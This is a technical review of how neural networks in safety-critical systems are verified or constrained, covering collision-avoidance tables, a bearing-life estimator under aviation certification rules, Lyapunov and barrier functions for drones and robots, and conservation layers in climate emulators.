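In this field, a safety net is a network combined with a small table that corrects its mistakes. Christensen and colleagues compare the network with the full table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system first looks for a stored advisory and uses the network only if it finds none. This reduced storage for HorizontalCAS by almost three orders of magnitude and for VerticalCAS by more than one.

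The combined system matches the table at every grid point, but the check does not cover the states in between. An earlier version certified whole regions, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft with no time left before losing vertical separation. Neither certificate proves that the system is safe, because both show only that it matches the table. Jeannin and colleagues had shown that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe in some encounters.

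Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a binary decision diagram instead of a network. The diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no tests on the digits of the state, with identical branches stored only once. This shrinks each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, or about 12 MB for all five, without changing any advisory. On four small embedded computers, a decision took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for a network.

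The diagrams are larger than the 3 MB of networks but would easily fit in 512 MB of memory. For encounters with one intruder, they remove the original reason for using networks. However, they store only the best advisory in each state, not the scores that ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory with several intruders. The networks approximate those scores, so they still have an advantage in such encounters.

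## A bearing-life estimator and the aviation certification rules

Engineers can check an ACAS Xu network against the table it replaces, but for bearing wear they have only sensor recordings and general knowledge, such as the fact that a worn bearing does not repair itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied what formal methods can prove about a network in this situation and how the proofs could support an approval. Their project, Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), ran from October 2021 to March 2023, according to Collins Aerospace.

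### Turning engineering knowledge into properties

The network uses a window of recent sensor measurements to estimate a bearing's remaining useful life, which is how long it can stay in service before it fails. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate to plan inspections and replacements for when a bearing needs them instead of at fixed intervals. An estimate that is too long can leave a worn bearing in the aircraft, and one that is too short wastes a good bearing.

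Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the estimator in *Benchmark* as a public test problem for verifiers. It consists of three convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the measurements. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

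Stability, in this field, means that a small change in the measurements does not make the estimate jump. (In control theory, a stable system is one that settles down after a disturbance.) Suppose the estimate for one window is 1,000 hours and engineers accept anything from 900 to 1,100 hours when the measurements change by up to 5 per cent. The verifier looks for the largest value of

max(f(x) − 1,100, 900 − f(x))

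over all permitted inputs x. If the largest value is zero or less, the property holds. An estimate of 1,130 hours would make it 30, which is a violation. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, uses this form for neural surrogates in general.

Monotonicity means that increasing an input never moves the output in the wrong direction. Let w be an indicator that rises with wear, such as the strength of a vibration, and let z stand for all the other inputs. The estimated life f should satisfy

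f(w′, z) ≤ f(w, z) whenever w′ ≥ w, for every z.

This is partial monotonicity, because the rule restricts how the estimate responds to w and leaves its response to z free.

The rule compares two inputs, so a verifier needs two copies of the network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's file format for specifications could not express this before version 2.0, released in 2026. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) replaced each global rule with many local ones, each covering inputs near one window from the test data. A local rule can require that the estimate never exceed its value at the test window when the signs of wear increase by up to 20 per cent. That value is a known number, so one copy of the network is enough.

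Such a local rule is weaker than monotonicity. Suppose the estimate is 1,000 hours at the test window, 700 hours with 10 per cent more wear and 900 hours with 20 per cent more. The rule holds because the estimate never exceeds 1,000 hours. But the estimate rises by 200 hours between 10 and 20 per cent more wear, which violates monotonicity.

The local proofs also don't cover windows far from the test data. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to bound the error of treating the local rules as representative of the global ones.

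### What the verifiers found

The benchmark has three kinds of property. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, give their input ranges:

| Property | What varies | What the verifier must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (the competition calls it robustness) | 2 to 16 inputs, by 5 to 40 per cent | The estimate stays close to its original value |
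| Monotonicity | A shift of 5 to 20 per cent from the test window | The estimate moves only in the expected direction |
| If-then | Inputs within given ranges | The estimate lies in an expected range |

These ranges can be both too narrow and too wide. A miscalibrated sensor shifts all its readings in the window, which may be more than 16 values, so a stability proof might not cover this error. Letting 16 readings vary independently by 40 per cent also allows measurements that no real bearing would produce, and a counterexample among these may not matter.

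Kirov and colleagues verified the properties by combining abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes bound propagation, with simulations that search for counterexamples. Some properties may remain undecided after both steps. Kirov and colleagues concluded that the approach was applicable to the estimator, but EASA lists the tools' scalability as a remaining challenge.

Results from the verification competition show how hard the public benchmark is, although the benchmark's instances are not the ForMuLA study's own tests. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that the tools proved some of the bearing properties and found counterexamples to others. Many proofs took 2 to 37 seconds, depending on the tool and the instance. The 2026 edition allowed six hours for all 62 instances, an average of nearly six minutes each.

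### Monotone by proof or by construction

A verifier can prove full monotonicity over an input domain by checking the sign of the network's slope. If ∂f/∂w is never positive in a box of inputs, the estimate never rises with w in that box. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) treats partial monotonicity as such a sign condition. Bound propagation can bound the slope from above, as ∂-CROWN does for the derivatives of a PINN.

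The alternative is a network that cannot be anything but monotone. For one wear indicator, take

f(w) = c − v₁ · ReLU(a₁w + b₁) − v₂ · ReLU(a₂w + b₂) − …

and keep every a and v positive, for example by setting a = e^α and letting training adjust α. When w rises, each weighted sum rises, and ReLU never turns a rise into a fall. The minus signs then ensure that the estimated life can only stay the same or fall. This is a hard constraint, so a verifier has nothing left to prove about monotonicity. Other inputs can enter the sums with weights of either sign.

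This construction also rules out some correct answers. Each ReLU that switches on makes the curve steeper, so the estimate's decline can speed up but never slow down. A bearing might lose most of its expected life when the first defect appears and then decline slowly, which this network could not represent. Adding more layers of ReLUs with positive weights does not help. Activation functions that level off, such as the sigmoid, remove this particular limit.

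*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) applies the idea to jet engines. Its model is a tree of fuzzy rules, in which a condition can be partly true, so an engine can count as somewhat worn. The damage estimate relies on a cumulative sum to stay monotonic, and that sum cannot fall as long as each step adds zero or more. The paper claims that a solver could complete the proofs for this class of model, unlike for an unconstrained network with a million parameters, but it reports no solver run and makes no certification claim.

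The same paper cautions that a limit on estimated damage does not cover failures that the rules do not account for. Proofs of monotonicity have the same weakness because they apply only to measured wear. If a crack's edge wears smooth and vibration drops for a while, a monotone estimator may predict a longer life even though the bearing has not recovered.

### What a regulator certifies

A mathematical certificate is a proof about a model, whereas regulatory certification is an authority's decision that a product meets the safety rules. The authority bases that decision on evidence about the whole development process and the intended use.

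For conventional aircraft software, that evidence follows the DO-178C standard. Developers trace the code back to requirements and measure how much of its structure their tests exercise. Code that can't be traced to a requirement, or that no test reaches, may do something nobody intended. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Collins engineer Cofer (2023) explains why these checks fail for neural networks. A single weight doesn't correspond to any requirement, and tests can easily exercise the whole network without revealing unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data.

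Learning assurance is meant to fill this gap. EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops vision systems for aircraft, adapted the V-shaped development cycle of conventional engineering into a W-shaped one, with extra stages for data and training. For the bearing estimator, the evidence would have to answer questions such as these:

- **Requirements.** How large an overestimate is acceptable, and for which bearings, speeds and temperatures?
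- **Data.** Do the recordings represent those conditions, including the faults that occur in service?
- **Training.** Does the network perform well on independent data, and does it behave sensibly between and around the training examples?
- **Implementation.** Does the software on the final computer preserve the properties of the trained network?
- **Operation.** What do maintenance staff do with the estimate, and how would they notice a broken sensor?

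A proof of stability or monotonicity resolves only part of the question about training. It cannot show that the recordings contain the right faults, so ForMuLA used statistical methods to check data quality. The proof also does not resolve the question about implementation.

A proof can still reveal problems that tests miss. Cofer describes how a formal analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

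ForMuLA also influenced EASA's guidance. Objective LM-11 had covered the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model. A stable algorithm produces a similar model when the training data change slightly, while a stable model gives a similar output when its input changes slightly. Collins Aerospace reports that the project helped to clarify the objective, which EASA then split in two.

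### Where approvals could start

One of two starting points Cofer proposed in 2023 is software whose failure would have only minor consequences. Developers could test a network in such software as a black box, and also describe its architecture, its data and the conditions it is meant for.

The other is a simple network with a few numerical inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. Cofer argued that such a network could qualify even for the most critical functions. The developers would need a full learning-assurance process and a justification that the network has no unintended behaviour. Formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data could provide this justification. He judged that complex networks, such as those for vision, could not yet meet these objectives.

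The bearing estimator has hundreds of inputs, so it fits the low-criticality route better. To rely on its estimates, an airline needs maintenance credit, which is permission to count monitoring towards scheduled maintenance. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* explains that this credit covers only tasks that do not affect safety. The operator's authority must also be satisfied that the algorithm is effective and reliable. A monotonicity proof could help show this, but the credit would still not cover tasks that affect safety.

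### The state of the rules

In Europe, EASA published AI roadmaps in 2020 and 2023, and planned to settle terminology and assurance objectives before approving the first applications. Issue 2 of its concept paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work in a team with them. There is also a draft of Issue 3, which *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, links to as a version "for comments". The concept papers are guidance, and EASA is developing formal rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742.

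ForMuLA contributed to a larger EASA research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which examined whether data are representative and whether a model generalises and is robust. EASA says the findings will support the rulemaking task. The *MLEAP Final Report* notes that, in several areas of the concept papers, research still has to find "efficient and practicable means of compliance". An applicant may therefore know what to demonstrate but have no agreed method for demonstrating it.

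The industry standard comes from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe. SAE first numbered it AS6983 and later ARP6983, and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. Cofer outlines the 2023 draft in four steps: train the model on data that represent its operating conditions, verify the trained model, implement it in software, and check that the implementation preserves the verified properties. The bearing estimator performs health monitoring, and *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* reported in 2026 that guidance for assuring the analytics in such monitoring was still being written.

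The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. A company seeking approval for a learned component agrees with the FAA on the evidence it needs through the issue paper process, a procedure for novel designs. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA follows the same approach and expects broader standards to come later. A simple application can therefore proceed before general rules exist, but the evidence agreed for one product may not suit the next. NASA (2024) compiled a list of the evidence needed to assure learned components in aircraft.

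ForMuLA's estimator supports maintenance on the ground, and the study did not lead to an approval for a safety-critical role. EASA describes the study as a demonstration, not a recommendation of any particular method or tool. The ACAS Xu networks would have a safety-critical role, but they exist only in research. These two cases do not show whether a regulator has approved another learned component for such a role.

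## Drones and robots that learn part of their own physics

Engineers know most of the physics of a drone's flight. Newton's laws give its acceleration from its weight, its tilt and the thrust of its rotors, but the air around the rotors adds forces that are hard to calculate near the ground. Engineers can keep the known equations and train a neural network to predict only the missing forces. A proof about the drone's motion then has to account for the network's errors.

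### The air under a landing drone

Close to the ground, the air pushed down by the rotors increases their lift. A controller that ignores this ground effect struggles to bring the drone all the way down. The usual formulas assume steady airflow, which a descending drone does not have. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, therefore wrote the motion as

mass × acceleration = weight + rotor thrust + f,

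where f is the force that the standard model leaves out. An expert pilot flew a 1.47 kg quadrotor by hand for about six minutes, partly at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m. The researchers measured or calculated every other term in the equation, solved for f, and trained a network with four hidden layers to predict it from the height, velocity, tilt and rotor commands. In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted force from the thrust it would otherwise request.

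This makes the calculation circular, because the prediction depends on the rotor commands that the controller is still choosing. The controller avoids this by using the commands from the previous time step in the prediction. Suppose the right command u satisfies u = 3 − 0.5u, where 0.5u is the force the network predicts. Starting from 0, the successive commands are 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, and they settle at 2. For u = 5 − 1.5u the answer is also 2, but the commands are 5, −2.5 and 8.75 and swing ever more widely, because the predicted force changes by more than the command does.

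The Lipschitz constant, which also appears in the error bounds for PINNs, measures this sensitivity. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which can stretch a vector by at most a factor σ(W). ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the factors. Shi and colleagues rescale every matrix during training,

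W ← W/σ(W) · γ^(1/n),

where n is the number of matrices and γ is the limit they want. With five matrices and γ = 32, each matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of 2 at most. This technique, spectral normalisation, is a hard constraint that holds for any training data. If γ is small enough, the commands settle as in the first example.

### From the Lipschitz limit to a stability proof

The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. If engineers can find one, they don't have to solve the system's equations to know that it approaches the target.

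For the drone, let s be the velocity error plus Λ times the position error, where Λ is a positive number. The Lyapunov function is V = ½ · m · s², with m for the mass. In one dimension, its rate of change satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −(K − Lρ) · s² + ε · |s|.

K is the strength with which the controller counters the error. L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and ρ limits how far the rotor commands change in one step relative to s. The product Lρ therefore accounts for the outdated commands in the prediction. The last term contains ε, the largest error in the predicted force. V falls whenever |s| is greater than ε/(K − Lρ), so the position error eventually shrinks to at most

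ε / (Λ · (K − Lρ)).

With illustrative values of K = 5, Lρ = 1, Λ = 2 and ε = 0.5 newtons, the drone ends up within about 6 cm of its planned path. The proof would fail if Lρ exceeded K, which is why the network needs a Lipschitz limit.

The theorem holds for any finite ε, but Shi and colleagues did not prove a value for it. They cite evidence that networks predict well on data similar to their training data. The Lipschitz limit restricts how quickly the prediction can change between recorded states, but the real force may change faster. They also justify the assumption about ρ only approximately, by arguing that the drone adjusts its tilt and motors much faster than it updates its position commands.

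In the flight tests, the drone rose to one metre and returned to the ground. Over 10 trajectories, the height error at landing was 13 cm without the learned term and zero with it, and sideways drift fell by as much as 90 per cent. The researchers then trained a new network on flights near a table and had the drone fly an ellipse that passed partly over it. The height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 cm.

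A purely linear model of the missing force reduced the height error but could not land the drone. Networks trained without spectral normalisation sometimes produced unexpected commands that crashed the drone. This supports the Lipschitz limit in practice, although Shi and colleagues do not give the number of crashes. The flights could not test the theorem's error bound, because the bound could not be calculated without a value for ε.

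### Learning the Lyapunov function

The Lyapunov function for Neural Lander is simple because the controller cancels most of the forces. For many other nonlinear systems, a Lyapunov function is hard to find. It can also show which starting states a system recovers from, for example whether a power grid returns to normal after a fault.

Take x' = −x + x³. From any starting point between −1 and 1, x returns to zero, and from any point beyond them it runs away. With V = x²,

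dV/dt = 2x · (−x + x³) = −2x² · (1 − x²),

which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except zero. Any interval from −r to r with r below 1 is therefore a region of attraction, a set of states from which the system stays inside and returns to the target. With more variables, the full set of recoverable states can have a complicated shape, and a simple V may capture only a small part of it.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, at the University of Waterloo, train a network W to follow this shape. They use Zubov's equation, a partial differential equation whose solution is zero at the target and reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the recoverable states. In one form it is

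(rate of change of W along the motion) = −α · ω(x) · (1 − W),

where α is a positive constant and ω is a function that engineers choose, positive everywhere except at the target. In the example above, W = x² solves it with α = 2 and ω = x². For harder systems, the researchers train W as a PINN on 300,000 collocation points.

dReal, a satisfiability solver that handles functions such as sine and tanh, then verifies the network. It only has to prove that the function W falls at a minimum rate wherever the value of W lies between two levels c₁ and c₂. Any function that passes is a valid certificate, even if it solves Zubov's equation poorly, so dReal does not have to bound the error in W. This is easier than certifying a PINN's solution.

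Close to the target, the rate at which W falls approaches zero, so the solver's tolerance for numerical error can produce false counterexamples. Liu and colleagues use a quadratic Lyapunov function derived from the linearised equations for this region. In a second check, they prove that every state with W below c₁ lies inside the quadratic function's verified region.

On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test, the verified region covered 95.6 per cent of the recoverable states. The established method, which searches for a polynomial by convex optimisation, covered 94.2 per cent. On a stiffer version of the oscillator, the verified region covered 85.1 per cent, compared with 70.9 per cent for the established method. An exact solution would allow c₂ to approach 1, but the solver could verify the stiffer case only up to c₂ = 0.64.

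Most of the networks had just two hidden layers of 30 units so that the solver could handle them. Verification took 7 to 16 minutes for the two oscillators and 13 hours for a 20-dimensional network of oscillators. These were numerical examples, and the proofs assume the equations are exact.

Random disturbances need a different certificate, because a large enough gust can overpower any controller. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, learn a function V that is never negative and falls on average until the system reaches its goal. V must also be at most 1 in every starting state and at least β in every unsafe state. Together, these conditions guarantee that the probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state is at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95 per cent when β is 20.

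Kong and colleagues split the state space into cells and use bound propagation to compute the worst violation of these conditions in each cell. The training loss adds up these violations, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold throughout the cells, whereas a loss computed at sampled points could be zero without proving this. The method worked for systems with up to five dimensions. For ten or more, they train on samples instead and show, with high confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. The 95 per cent figure would follow only if the conditions also held in that part.

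### Keeping a robot on the right side of a wall

A Lyapunov function shows that a system approaches a target. To keep a robot out of a forbidden area, engineers use a control barrier function h, which is positive or zero in every safe state and negative elsewhere. The controller must obey

dh/dt ≥ −κ · h,

with κ a positive number. The robot may approach the edge of the safe area, but the permitted speed of approach falls to zero as it gets there.

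Suppose a robot moves along a line with a wall at x = 0, and its controller sets its velocity directly, so x' = u. With h = x and κ = 1, the rule is u ≥ −x. At x = 0.5, the rule changes a requested velocity of −2 to −0.5. If the robot then keeps moving toward the wall as fast as the rule permits, its position after time t is 0.5 · e^(−t), which never reaches zero.

If a steady push of −0.3 acts on the robot and the model leaves it out, the fastest permitted approach becomes x' = −x − 0.3. The robot crosses the wall after about one second and drifts towards x = −0.3, where the rule first requires enough forward velocity to cancel the push.

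The other assumptions behind the rule can fail too:

| Assumption | How it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No outside push | A steady push of −0.3 | The robot drifts to x = −0.3 |
| Exact position | The sensor reads 0.1 too high | The robot drifts to x = −0.1 |
| Sufficient motor power | The push is −0.3 and the motor can give at most +0.2 | The robot keeps moving through the wall at 0.1 per second |
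| Continuous control | The robot holds the command −0.5 for 1.5 seconds from x = 0.5 | The robot reaches x = −0.25 |

If engineers know that the push never exceeds 0.3, they can tighten the rule to u ≥ −x + 0.3. The robot then stays on the safe side if the motor can deliver the required velocity. However, at x = 0.5, its permitted speed towards the wall drops from 0.5 to 0.2, even when nothing is pushing it. A push of 0.5 would still carry it to x = −0.2. The guarantee depends on the disturbance bound being correct, just as the guarantee for Neural Lander depends on ε.

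### Barrier rules inside a network

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) places the barrier rule in the network's last layer. Earlier layers propose a command, and the last layer finds the closest command that obeys the rule. This is a projection, like those used for grid dispatch, except that the permitted set depends on the robot's state. Because the layer is differentiable, training can take its corrections into account.

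BarrierNet also learns how strict the rule should be. In the wall example, the rule becomes u ≥ −p · x, where the network sets a positive p from its observations. At x = 0.5, a requested velocity of −2 is allowed with p = 4 but changed to −0.5 with p = 1. In the ideal model, the robot never crosses the wall with either value, so the network can set p for performance without losing the guarantee.

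Most robots control acceleration, not velocity, so the rule needs two stages. If v is the velocity, u the acceleration, and p₁ and p₂ are constant, the conditions are

v + p₁x ≥ 0 and u ≥ −(p₁ + p₂) · v − p₁p₂ · x.

With both constants equal to 1, a robot at x = 0.5 moving at −0.5 satisfies the first condition, and the second makes it brake at 0.5 or more. A robot at the same place moving at −2 violates the first condition and can hit the wall after a third of a second, even if it obeys the second condition. The theorem therefore covers only robots that satisfy both conditions at the start. When p₁ varies, the exact rule also contains the rate of change of p₁, which Xiao and colleagues set to zero in their robot tests.

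All of these tests were simulations. In one, cars merging from two roads had to keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. The researchers trained 10 networks with the layer to imitate an optimal controller that drives right at this limit, and the gap could fall slightly below 1.8 seconds between control updates. When trained to imitate a more cautious controller, all 10 networks kept the gap. Ordinary networks without the layer sometimes broke the limit, whichever controller they imitated.

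In another test, a robot had to drive around a circular obstacle. With BarrierNet, the robot avoided the obstacle even when the researchers made it larger than in training, whereas with an ordinary network the robot hit it. A barrier layer with fixed settings also prevented collisions, but the robot took a wider path.

#### Successors from 2026

Barrier rules can contradict each other. If one rule requires u ≥ 1 and another u ≤ 0, no command satisfies both and the projection has no answer. Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026), in *PoSafeNet*, rank the rules where a ranking makes sense and apply them one after another, with the more important ones later. For a rule of the form A · u ≥ c, each correction is a single formula:

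u + Aᵀ · ReLU(c − A · u) / ‖A‖².

In the wall example, A = 1 and c = −0.5, so the formula changes a command of −2 to −0.5. The layer always returns a command, but it may break a rule to satisfy a more important one. For rules without a ranking, the proof requires that correcting a command to satisfy one rule never breaks another. Wong and colleagues designed their navigation and robot-arm tasks to meet this condition. Their camera-based driving task may not meet it, so they describe its safety as empirical.

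When a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, both routes are safe, but their average leads into the obstacle. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) describes such a choice as a union of convex sets. A second network estimates which set is closest, and the layer projects the output onto that set. If the estimate is wrong, the correction is larger, but the output is still safe. In benchmarks with a point whose acceleration the network controls, the system remained safe when it started from any state in the verified sets, which were more than three times as large as those from an earlier verification method.

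*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer designed to run quickly on a small computer. Unlike the alternating corrections in the grid example, this layer starts at the centre of an ellipse of safe commands and moves towards the network's proposal without leaving the ellipse. It can therefore stop after any number of steps and still give a safe command, and a formula gives an upper bound on the distance between that command and the exact projection.

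The safety layer was tested on a simulated drone that flies through mazes with a laser scanner. The layer's commands also keep the drone clear of the walls between control updates, which removes one weakness of BarrierNet. On 72 mazes, a network without the layer hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. The same network with the layer hit none, but it reached the goal less often overall. An untrained network with the layer also hit no walls, but it never reached a goal.

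Training with the layer in place helped with a smaller training set but not with the full one. With 10,000 training examples, the drone reached its goal in 102 of 108 flights, compared with 60 when the researchers added the layer only after training. With the full set of about 83,000 examples, it reached its goal in 96 flights when trained with the layer and 102 when the layer was added afterward.

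The guarantee assumes no wind. When Findeisen and colleagues added a gust from the side, some flights left the region the layer was meant to keep them in, even though every command obeyed the rule. The push in the wall example caused the same failure.

### Networks with an energy balance

The energy balance of the port-Hamiltonian networks from the background section does not keep a robot in a safe region, because the robot's motors or the wind can add energy. Engineers can make the resting point stable by requiring the learned energy function to be convex with its minimum there, but Drgoňa and colleagues note that this can be too restrictive. For example, a system with two resting positions has an energy function with two separate minima, which a convex function cannot have.

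In *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026) let the energy have several wells but make it grow without limit far from the origin, so every set of states below a given energy is bounded. They then calculate how strong an input can be before it pushes the model's state out of such a set.

Take z' = −0.5z + u, with energy H = ½ · z². The energy changes at the rate

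dH/dt = −0.5z² + z · u.

At the edge of the region where |z| ≤ 2, damping removes energy at a rate of 2, and the input adds it at a rate of at most 2 · |u|, so the model cannot leave the region if |u| ≤ 1. If an unknown disturbance of up to 0.3 also acts on the model, the limit on |u| falls to 0.7.

The margin can disappear if damping acts on only some of the variables. A mass moving at velocity v on a spring loses energy to friction at a rate proportional to v², while a push u adds energy at the rate v · u. Near a turning point v is tiny, so even a weak push adds more energy than friction removes, and the mass can cross the energy limit. For their easily computed bound, Betteti and colleagues therefore also have to assume that the model loses energy in the direction that leads out of the region at every point on the region's edge.

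The energy-based network trained on half-second trajectories from a nano-drone's flight data and then predicted five seconds ahead. Its error was 369 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 1,364 for an unconstrained network. In the example shown, its predicted path also stayed inside the certified region, while the unconstrained network's path left it after about two seconds. Staying inside the region does not guarantee accuracy, and the energy-based network's error was 29 times larger at five seconds than at half a second. On a type of flight missing from the training data, it was less accurate than the unconstrained network over the first half-second.

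The certificate applies to the learned model. To extend it to the drone, engineers would need a proven limit on how much the drone can differ from the model, like ε in the Neural Lander proof. Betteti and colleagues leave this to future work.

### What the trials tested

The table sets the tests on drones and vehicles side by side, with the most recent first.

| Study | Platform | Runs | Violations | Assumption tested |
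|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeisen and colleagues | Simulated drone | 1,296 flights without the layer, repeated with it | 18 wall contacts without the layer, none with it | No wind (in a separate gust test, some flights left the safe region) |
| Betteti and colleagues | Nano-drone flight data, with no controller in use | Predictions over 0.5 and 5 seconds | None in the example shown | None: the certificate covers only the learned model |
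| Xiao and colleagues | Simulated cars | 10 trained networks for each type of training data | Gap slightly below 1.8 seconds with one type | Continuous control |
| Shi and colleagues | Real 1.47 kg quadrotor, indoors | 10 take-off and landing trajectories | No safety limit to violate | Small error in the predicted air force, but with no stated bound |

Of these four, only Neural Lander controlled a real machine, and its flights tested the learned force under favourable conditions. Seventeen motion-capture cameras tracked the drone 100 times a second, so the controller had a far better estimate of the drone's position than it normally would outdoors. The tests did not include wind, and Shi and colleagues suggested flights in front of an array of fans as a next step.

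## Weather and climate models with conservation laws built in

Neural Lander's cameras kept measuring the drone's position, so its controller could correct errors as they arose. A learned weather model starts from an estimate of the current weather and receives no further measurements. It predicts temperature, wind, humidity and pressure all over the globe six hours ahead, and uses each prediction as the input for the next. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, and a simulated century takes about 146,000.

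Conventional models calculate each step from the equations of physics. A learned model has no such equations unless engineers add them, so it can create or destroy air, water and energy. The total mass of dry air should stay constant. The water in the air should change only by evaporation minus precipitation, and the energy only by what flows in and out. Rainfall also cannot be negative, and snowfall cannot exceed total precipitation.

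The first version of the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), a surrogate for a conventional model of the atmosphere, had no conservation laws built in. *ACE* (2023) reports that the emulator's global water budget was usually off by less than 0.1 mm a day but sometimes by 0.4 mm, compared with typical rainfall of 3 mm a day. The average surface pressure due to dry air deviated by up to 150 pascals, about 0.15 per cent of the total, though it did not drift steadily over the years.

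Such errors matter more in long runs. The atmosphere holds only about 25 mm of water, so a steady leak of 0.1 mm a day would remove 1 mm during a ten-day forecast and all of it in 250 days. According to the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), century-long runs were the reason the next version, ACE2, was made to conserve air and water exactly.

### Computing the last term from the budget

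An exact conservation layer leaves one term of a budget for the budget equation to supply. For water in a column of air, the equation is

change in stored water = evaporation − rain.

A fixed final layer makes the water budget a hard constraint. For example, if the network predicts 3.0 mm of evaporation and a 0.2 mm increase in stored water, the layer sets the rain to 2.8 mm.

In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019), Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues built such layers into a network that predicts how clouds and convection heat and moisten a column of air. The network predicts 214 of the 218 outputs, and the layers compute the other four so that the results conserve water, energy, solar radiation and infrared radiation. The table compares this design with a network trained with a loss penalty and a network with no constraint. Both columns give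 mean squared values in (W/m²)².

| Model | Prediction error | Violation of the four laws |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Network, no constraint | 149 | 90 |
| Network, penalty with 1 per cent of the loss weight | 151 | 38 |
| Network, conservation layers | 152 | about 10⁻⁹ |

The layers removed the violation, apart from rounding, and raised the error by only 2 per cent. The penalty left more than a third of the violation. When Beucler and colleagues gave the penalty 99 per cent of the weight, the violation fell to 3 but the error rose to 380. The unconstrained network was about twice as accurate as linear regression but violated the conservation laws more.

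The computed term collects the errors of the others, as the slack bus does in a power grid. If the evaporation in the example is 0.1 mm too high and the change in storage 0.1 mm too low, the rain comes out 0.2 mm too high. The networks did worse at whichever height in the column Beucler and colleagues chose for the layers to compute the heating and moistening. Giving the computed terms more weight in the loss reduced this error but raised the total error. Computing them only after training was usually worse than including the layers in training. In one case, it gave the computed moisture term a squared error of 240, compared with 44.

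A network like this is meant to work inside a conventional climate model, whose grid is too coarse for individual clouds. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, a hybrid of this kind that combines a solver for large-scale air motion with learned components for processes the solver leaves out. The solver's equations alone do not make a hybrid conserve water or energy, because the learned components can add or remove both.

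### Correcting the whole atmosphere

ACE2 corrects the network's output after every six-hour step. If the average pressure of dry air has changed since the previous step, the corrector subtracts the change from the surface pressure everywhere. For water, it multiplies the rainfall everywhere by

r = (global evaporation − change in stored water) / (global rainfall the network predicted).

With 3.0 mm of evaporation and a 0.1 mm rise in storage, rainfall has to average 2.9 mm. If the network predicted an average of 2.5 mm, r is 2.9/2.5 = 1.16, so rainfall increases by 16 per cent wherever the network predicted any and stays at zero elsewhere.

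*ACE2* (2024) describes its conservation of dry air and moisture as exact, but only globally, so air could vanish over Europe and reappear over Australia without breaking the rule. ACE2 does not conserve energy exactly, partly because the energy budget is more complicated and partly because conventional models also have sizeable errors in it. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) added global corrections for air, water and energy to FuXi, a learned weather model.

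In *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained ACE2 with and without the correction. In three-day forecasts, the correction reduced the maximum drift in dry-air pressure from 1,332 Pa to 0.06 Pa. It also eliminated negative rainfall, which the uncorrected model predicted over a third of the globe. These results probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers started from a released network that had been trained with the corrector. The first ACE, which never had a corrector, drifted by only 150 Pa.

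The effect on accuracy was much smaller. After one day, the correction reduced the temperature error by 1 per cent and the rainfall error by 2.6 per cent. After three days, it made no difference to the rainfall error, and over 10 and 30 days the rainfall error was about 2 per cent higher with the correction. The longer comparisons used only three training runs, and all the test months came from 1940, which was in the released network's training data.

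#### When the network relies on the corrector

A corrector can hide a network's growing errors. *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (Chapman, Schreck and Sha, 2026) reports this in CAMulator, another climate emulator with the same rainfall correction as ACE2. Over 18 passes through the training data, the global rainfall the network predicted before correction went from 4 per cent too low to 20 per cent too low. The corrector made up the difference, so the water budget balanced to machine precision throughout.

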